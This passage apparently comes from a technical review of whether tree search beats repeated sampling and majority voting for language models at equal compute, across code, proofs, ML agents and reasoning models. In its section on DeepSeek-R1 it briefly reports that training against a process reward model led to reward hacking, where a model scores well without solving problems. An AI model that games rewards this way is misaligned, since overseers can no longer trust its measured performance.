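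A revision takes more compute than a new program because the model must also read the earlier programs and their test reports, so matching the number of calls does not match compute. If the problem statement and each program are 500 tokens long and each test report is 200, a new program takes 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, while the third revision in a row takes 2,600 input tokens and 500 output tokens. If output tokens cost three times as much as input tokens, as they did for the GPT-4 model that Kapoor and colleagues used, that revision costs about twice as much as a new program. Repeated sampling could therefore generate up to twice as many programs for the same money if most of the tree were that deep.

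Repeated sampling uses the test results only to pick its final answer, so some of the gain may come from revising with feedback, whatever the search policy. Standard MCTS also revised programs but did worse than the adaptive search, so the policy probably mattered too. A run that chose at random between revising and starting afresh would have helped separate the two effects.

*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive programming problems. Each method has the same stated compute budget per problem, but the baseline is weak. The paper's own method combines parts of earlier solutions and splits the task into subgoals that it can check separately.

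| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.3% | 24.9% | 28.3% |
| Majority voting | 27.8% | 26.3% | 29.4% |
| MCTS with a prompted step scorer | 30.6% | 30.3% | 34.0% |
| Bidirectional evolutionary search | 31.9% | 33.1% | 37.1% |

Both searches beat majority voting, but voting suits code badly because correct programs can be written in many ways. Voting gained less than two points over a single answer. The table doesn't include best-of-n with the same checks, which is the obvious comparison. The checks are also inexact, since the model writes them itself. On AIME problems, where answers are numbers and voting works well, MCTS ranged from 1.7 points ahead of voting to 3.4 behind.

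### Agents that improve machine-learning code

Machine-learning agents write code that trains a model, then run and revise the code to improve the model's score on validation data. Their search policy determines which version they work on next. Their operators are the kinds of change they can make, such as drafting a new solution or fixing a bug.

Toledo and colleagues (2025) studied the search policy and the operators separately. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that, in their work, policies such as MCTS and evolutionary algorithms brought only marginal benefits when the agent used the operators of AIDE, an existing system, and that the operators were a key bottleneck. If all the revisions an agent can make are similar in quality, choosing better which version to revise won't help much.

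Sakana AI's adaptive search also ran on AIDE in three machine-learning competitions, with 128 calls to DeepSeek-V3. Both variants tested beat repeated sampling in two of the competitions. In the third, one variant finished ahead and the other slightly behind. Toledo and colleagues compared search methods with one another, so these results do not contradict theirs. Repeated sampling has no revision operator, and it may have lost more for that reason than because it lacks a tree.

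*FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. A simple greedy agent, which always builds on its best version so far, nearly matched the best tree-search agent, and both did much better than the other four. The greedy agent tended to do better when there were many ways to improve a solution, and tree search when there were few. A seventh agent, which explored more broadly once progress stalled, beat all six. Neither the amount of compute used nor the diversity of solutions was significantly associated with final performance.

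In these tasks, a program can compute the validation score exactly, but that score only estimates performance on new data. Toledo and colleagues found a gap between the two that can misdirect the search. If 128 solutions were equally good and their validation scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Repeated sampling would return the solution with that score, and a search would also use calls to revise it.

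### Where search has room to win

Formal proof has three features that favor search, and HumanEval has them to a much smaller degree. One is that single attempts rarely succeed on the hardest problems. DeepSeek's search used 102,400 generations to solve at least six miniF2F problems that remained unsolved after sampling the same number of whole proofs. The chance that any one whole proof solves these problems is therefore probably far below 1 in 10,000. On HumanEval, GPT-4's first attempt fails on only one problem in ten, so search can improve results only on those problems.

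Lean also gives feedback before the proof is finished, which changes what the model writes next. Most of search's advantage disappeared when the model wasn't given the proof state, even though Lean still rejected invalid tactics. For code, tests give similar feedback only after the model has written a complete program.

The third feature is a state that the search can reuse with little compute. BFS-Prover's generator needs only the current proof state to propose a tactic, so its prompt need not grow with every step. In Sakana AI's search, by contrast, the prompt for each revision includes all the programs that led to it. Proof states can still become long, and Xin, Xi and colleagues warn that complex ones may not fit in a 7B model's context window.

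Search may also work well without feedback on partial answers if the score for finished ones is exact and finely graded. One example is packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Xu and colleagues added their method to ShinkaEvolve, a system in which GPT-5 repeatedly modifies programs, and raised the average result over three runs from 2.478 to 2.623 with the same budget. The best human result they list is 2.634. The score reflects every slight improvement, so the search can build on solutions that are still far from the record. However, the experiment compared the method only with other search systems, not with independent sampling.

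## Search on models trained to reason at length

In a tree search, a program handles the trial and error. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to do much of this trial and error within a single sample.

### Trial and error inside one sample

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model. A first version, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct final answers in the required format, whatever the reasoning looked like. Training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

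A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer and began to include checks and second approaches, although nobody had given it examples of backtracking. Its single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In one answer, it squares both sides of an equation, writes "Wait, wait" and restarts the derivation. On the problem about Beth's cookies, such a model might write "4 × 12 = 48 cookies", then "wait, each batch is two dozen", and continue with 96.

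The finished model, R1, scored 79.8%. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 9.3% with one sample and 13.4% with a vote over 64 samples. On a wider collection of contest problems from 2024, voting over 16 GPT-4o samples barely helped, although it used more tokens than one answer from R1. DeepSeek argues that this is because independent samples cannot build on one another. But R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than answer length, so the gap does not show how best to use a fixed amount of compute with one model.

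R1 still gains from sampling. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, voting raised its score to 86.7% (26 problems). Coverage, the share of problems that at least one of 64 samples solved, was 90.0% (27 problems). Better selection among those samples could therefore add only one problem. To gain more, a search would have to solve problems that all 64 samples got wrong.

### Steps and scores in a long trace

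A trace is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Each new line of a short solution usually advances the argument, but a long trace also contains restatements, false starts and checks, so it is less clear where a search should branch. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) splits traces into steps at blank lines and finds that the first token of a step largely determines what kind of step follows. Its search therefore chooses among opening tokens instead of comparing whole steps.

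The length of reasoning traces also makes search harder. In the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, a trace from Qwen3-32B averaged about 11,200 tokens, or 224 steps of 50 tokens each. A scorer without a cache would reread the trace from the start at every step, processing 1.26 million tokens in total, more than 100 times the trace's length. Even with a cache, the search has to stop 224 times for a score.

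The evaluator's scores are also less informative when the model can correct itself. The break-even model assumed no self-correction, so a search lost nothing by dropping "48 cookies". Suppose the model corrects that count and reaches the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 95% when the first step is right. Even a perfect evaluator then raises the chance of a right answer by only 15 percentage points when it picks the right step over the wrong one. An evaluator that marks every invalid line as a failure would prune many traces that would have succeeded.

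Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested how late in a trace the answer can still change. They cut finished traces three-quarters of the way through and had the model write the rest again. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science questions, traces that had ended in a right answer reached it again 66.0% of the time, while traces that had ended in a wrong answer repeated it 22.3% of the time. The other 77.7% did not all recover, since some reached a different wrong answer. On AIME 2025, the figures were 95.5% and 61.7%. Partial traces therefore differ in ways an evaluator could detect, but on hard questions a trace that is three-quarters finished can still end in either a right or a wrong answer.

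Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, work out when switching approach after a failure is worthwhile. Suppose there are *m* approaches to a problem, one of which succeeds with probability *h* and the rest with a lower probability *l*. After a failed attempt, the model either stays with its approach or picks another at random. Switching helps if the chance *p* of starting with the good approach satisfies

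p < (1 − l) / [(1 − l) + (m − 1)(1 − h)]

With three approaches, *h* = 0.8 and *l* = 0.1, the limit is 0.69, so a model that starts with the best approach two times in three would still gain from switching. This is because a failure is evidence that it started with a worse approach. Choraria and colleagues did not test this part of their theory, because the word "wait" in a trace may introduce either a new approach or repetition.

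### One longer sample or several shorter ones

With a model trained to reason at length, a user can also use extra compute to let one sample run longer, instead of running tree search or drawing more samples. A program can force the model to continue by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with "Wait".

The choice between longer samples and more samples depends on whether efficiency is measured in tokens or waiting time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, gave the reasoning model s1.1-32B between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens on MATH-500. One longer sample used tokens more efficiently than a majority vote over samples of fixed length, but voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because the samples ran in parallel.

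A model can also write several complete solutions in a row, reading the earlier ones before each new attempt. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that this does worse than independent sampling on competition mathematics and code. It gives three possible reasons: a final vote combines the answers from independent samples, sequential attempts need longer contexts, and a model that has read its earlier answers explores less.

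Longer traces are not always better. Agarwal and colleagues compared short and long traces on problems for which a model had produced both. On hard problems, R1 was right in 61% of its short traces and 48% of its long ones, while Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its short traces and 45% of its long ones. On easy problems, short traces did better for every model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference between models to the reinforcement learning algorithm, but they did not test this by training the same model with each algorithm. They also class QwQ-32B as a model that does better with short traces, though its accuracy on hard problems was 58% for both lengths.

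### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a short account of two failed attempts, one with process reward models (PRMs) and one with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

DeepSeek gives three reasons for dropping the process reward model (PRM). First, a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, training against a model-based PRM leads to reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without solving the problem. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more compute and complicates training.

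To apply MCTS, DeepSeek prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps and searched over them with a pre-trained value model. It then trained both models on the answers found and repeated the cycle, much as AlphaZero did for board games. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so DeepSeek capped the number of extensions per partial solution, which could leave the search stuck on a mediocre branch. The cycle also depends on a value model that keeps improving, and DeepSeek found such a model hard to train.

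DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts to use process reward models (PRMs) and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is weak evidence on whether search beats sampling. It gives no scores, compute budgets or comparison with independent samples. Both attempts came early in the project, so they presumably did not search over R1's own long traces. Most importantly, the problems DeepSeek reports concern training. It writes that a PRM is good at ranking finished answers and can assist a guided search, and that MCTS can improve results at inference with a pre-trained value model. It also suggests MCTS as a possible complement to R1's long reasoning, and warns that its failures do not show that these methods cannot produce good reasoning models.

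The account is better evidence about the alternative to search, since training that rewarded only the final answer produced a strong reasoning model without step labels or a tree. It also fits the experience of search with trained scorers, where unclear steps and exploitable scores caused many of the problems.

### Beam search against voting

Agarwal and colleagues ran eight open models, six of them trained for reasoning, on AIME 2024, both halves of AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. They limited each trace to between 5,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the model. Beam search kept eight partial traces, and voting used eight samples.

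The table gives totals over the 60 AIME problems for the seven models that have beam search results. The last two models had no special training for reasoning.

| Model | AIME, beam search | AIME, majority vote | GPQA, beam search | GPQA, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 41 | 49 | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 35 | 42 | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 41 | 49 | 68.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 51 | 69.2% | 69.2% |
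| GPT-OSS-120B | 43 | 49 | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 18 | 39 | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 15 | 23 | 56.6% | 58.1% |

With the four datasets counted separately, beam search lost 24 of 28 comparisons, tied two and won two, one by a single problem and the other by three. Token use was similar for most models. With QwQ-32B, for example, beam search used 107,000 tokens per problem and voting used 106,000. Wider beams did not help, and accuracy dropped sharply for R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam held more than two partial traces.

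This beam search ranks partial text by its probability under the generator, without a step scorer. Agarwal and colleagues ran the models through a commercial service and tested only methods it allowed. The result is strong evidence against searching for the most probable trace, but it does not cover beam search with a PRM. On earlier models, widening the beam helped with a PRM but not with scores based on the model's own probabilities.

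They also tested voting over only the shortest or the longest traces. Dropping the short traces never beat a vote over all the traces that used the same number of tokens. With QwQ-32B, taking the shortest trace solved 45 of the 60 AIME problems at a reported 10,400 tokens per problem. But that figure apparently leaves out the other seven traces, which run until the first one finishes. The shortest trace averaged 9,600 tokens, so eight traces stopped at that point would have used about 77,000. That would be about 28% fewer tokens than a full vote, rather than the 90% fewer that the reported figure implies.

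Agarwal and colleagues recommend that users with plenty of compute take a majority vote over as many samples as possible, for every type of model and for both easy and hard problems.

### Refining a few attempts or starting new ones

Choraria and colleagues argue that whether a model gains from depth, meaning further work on a few promising attempts, or needs the breadth of independent samples depends on its diversity, meaning how much its samples vary in approach. Base models, which have been trained only on large amounts of text, tend to be diverse, while models trained further to follow instructions or to reason tend to repeat a few approaches. Base models also have a much larger gap between coverage and single-sample accuracy, so that gap can serve as a rough sign of diversity.

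Their theory splits a budget of *N* samples into a fraction α for finding approaches and the rest for refining the best one. If the best approach succeeds with probability θ\* and an ordinary sample with probability θ̄, refinement matches independent sampling when

α ≤ 1 − 1/R, where R = log(1 − θ\*) / log(1 − θ̄)

Suppose the best approach succeeds 40% of the time, every other approach succeeds 10% of the time, and the budget is 16 samples. If the model picks the best approach in 30% of samples, the formula allows nine samples for exploration, which is enough to find that approach with 95% probability. If the model picks it in only 10% of samples, the formula allows 11, but finding it with the same probability takes 29. The theory also assumes that some method can identify the best approach once it has been sampled, which is the hard part of any search.

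The experiment used 1,024 problems from the hardest level of DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. The baseline was coverage with 16 independent samples. The depth methods generated 32 openings of up to 256 tokens, kept six that differed from one another, and used the other ten attempts for refinement. One method branched from points in a failed attempt where the model had been uncertain about the next token. The other had the model criticize the failed attempt and write a new one. Each solution could have up to 7,168 tokens, or 11,264 for the reasoning models and both Nemotron models.

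| Model | 16 independent samples | Branching | Critique and rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen-3 4B, instruction-tuned | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3 7B, reasoning | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B, reasoning | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruction-tuned | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
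| Nemotron-3 30B, instruction-tuned | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

Depth hurt two of the three base models badly and helped both reasoning models. Choraria and colleagues also measured diversity directly with a score that estimates how many distinct responses a set of samples contains. Base models scored higher than instruction-tuned ones in all three families.

Diversity may not be the cause, though. The OLMo base model gained from both methods, and the Qwen reasoning model gained far more from refinement despite being more diverse than its instruction-tuned counterpart. The results track baseline coverage at least as closely. The five models below 86% had more room to improve, and all of them gained, while the three at 90% or more lost or gained less than a point.

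Some of that room for improvement came from the token limit. The instruction-tuned Nemotron model often ran out of tokens before it answered, and Choraria and colleagues say this explains both its low baseline and its large gain. The reasoning models may have had the same problem, since the limit of 11,264 tokens is about the average length of a Qwen3-32B trace in the other study. If so, a branch that starts from an existing opening could help by reaching an answer in fewer tokens.

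The methods also refined an attempt only when the answer key showed that it was wrong, which a user could do only with an exact checker. Choraria and colleagues tested no PRMs. They report that changing the prompt substantially altered how well the tree methods worked.

### Votes that survive a second ending

The sampling baseline has also improved. Iwase and colleagues turned their observation about cut traces into a voting rule called prefix consistency. The model writes a trace, the program removes the last quarter, and the model writes a new ending. If the original and new endings give the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. If they differ, each answer gets a smaller vote, one-eighth in the version that did best on the hardest problems.

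Suppose five traces on the cookie problem give the answers 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6. A plain vote returns 3. With a second ending, one of the traces for 3 repeats its answer, and the other two change to 6 and 0.5. Both traces for 6 repeat their answer. The answer 3 now has 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25 votes, and 6 has 1 + 1 + 1/8 = 2.125, so the rule returns 6, which is correct. Generating the second endings takes about as much compute as 1.25 more traces.

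With many samples and only two possible answers, plain voting finds the right one if the model gives it more than half the time. Prefix consistency needs a share of only

r_W / (r_C + r_W)

where r_C and r_W are the rates at which right and wrong answers repeat. With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, 66.0% and 22.3%, the share is about 25%.

Iwase and colleagues tested five reasoning models on four mathematics and science benchmarks. They measured how many tokens each method needed to reach 99% of plain voting's maximum accuracy gain over a single sample, counting all generated tokens, including the second endings. Prefix consistency needed up to 21 times fewer tokens than plain voting, with a median of 4.6 times fewer across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

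The largest saving depends on that strict target. It comes from GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, where plain voting levels off at 50.0%:

| Target accuracy | Share of the possible gain | Plain voting | Prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.0% | 75% | 45,000 tokens | 29,000 tokens |
| 48.4% | 90% | 107,000 tokens | 56,000 tokens |
| 49.8% | 99% | 2.5 million tokens | 120,000 tokens |

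Plain voting uses almost all of its 2.5 million tokens to gain the last 1.4 points. For a user satisfied with 48.4%, the saving is about half.

Prefix consistency can also exceed the accuracy limit of plain voting. With Ministral3-14B on AIME 2025, it scored above 61% with 5 million tokens per problem, while plain voting levels off at 57.6%. It did worse than plain voting with Nemotron3-30B, whose single samples were already right 90.2% of the time on the same problems. With that model, a rule that stops sampling once the leading answer is clear used about a fifth of plain voting's tokens.

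Whether this method still counts as simple sampling depends on the definition, but it is closer to voting with a built-in reliability check than to a search. It branches from partial solutions, and the second ending is a rollout like those MCTS uses to estimate value, but the program never scores a partial trace to decide whether to continue it. It gives every trace one new ending at the same relative position, prunes nothing, and takes only two parallel rounds. A tree search that beats plain voting on a reasoning model may therefore still lose to sampling with a better vote.

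### Tree search on reasoning models at equal budgets

The clearest recent result in favor of trees uses no evaluator. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) compares independent samples with trees that fork at evenly spaced or random points. For the same number of generated tokens, both kinds of tree had higher coverage than independent samples, and evenly spaced forks did better than random ones. The paper attributes the gain to branches sharing their openings. For example, if a 10,000-token trace is kept and also continued afresh from its 25%, 50% and 75% marks, the four resulting answers take 25,000 tokens instead of 40,000.

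Four answers that share an opening are less independent than four separate ones, so the gain depends on how often the model can still change its approach after the branches split. The comparison also measures only coverage. A vote over the answers could select a wrong one that several branches reached because of their shared opening.

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), a search guided by the model's own confidence scored 79%, while ordinary random sampling scored 84%. The search's returned responses averaged 2,129 tokens, compared with 3,419 for sampling. A version that also dropped branches with low-confidence endings scored 82% with 2,333 tokens. These counts exclude the branches that the search generated and discarded, so they do not show that search saved compute.

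*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* compared MCTS with repeated sampling at equal output tokens. It ran Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode off because long traces would have used up much of the budget. The largest budget was 30,000 tokens per problem, enough for fewer than three traces of the average length that Agarwal and colleagues measured for that model. So few traces would hardly allow a tree to branch or a majority vote to form.
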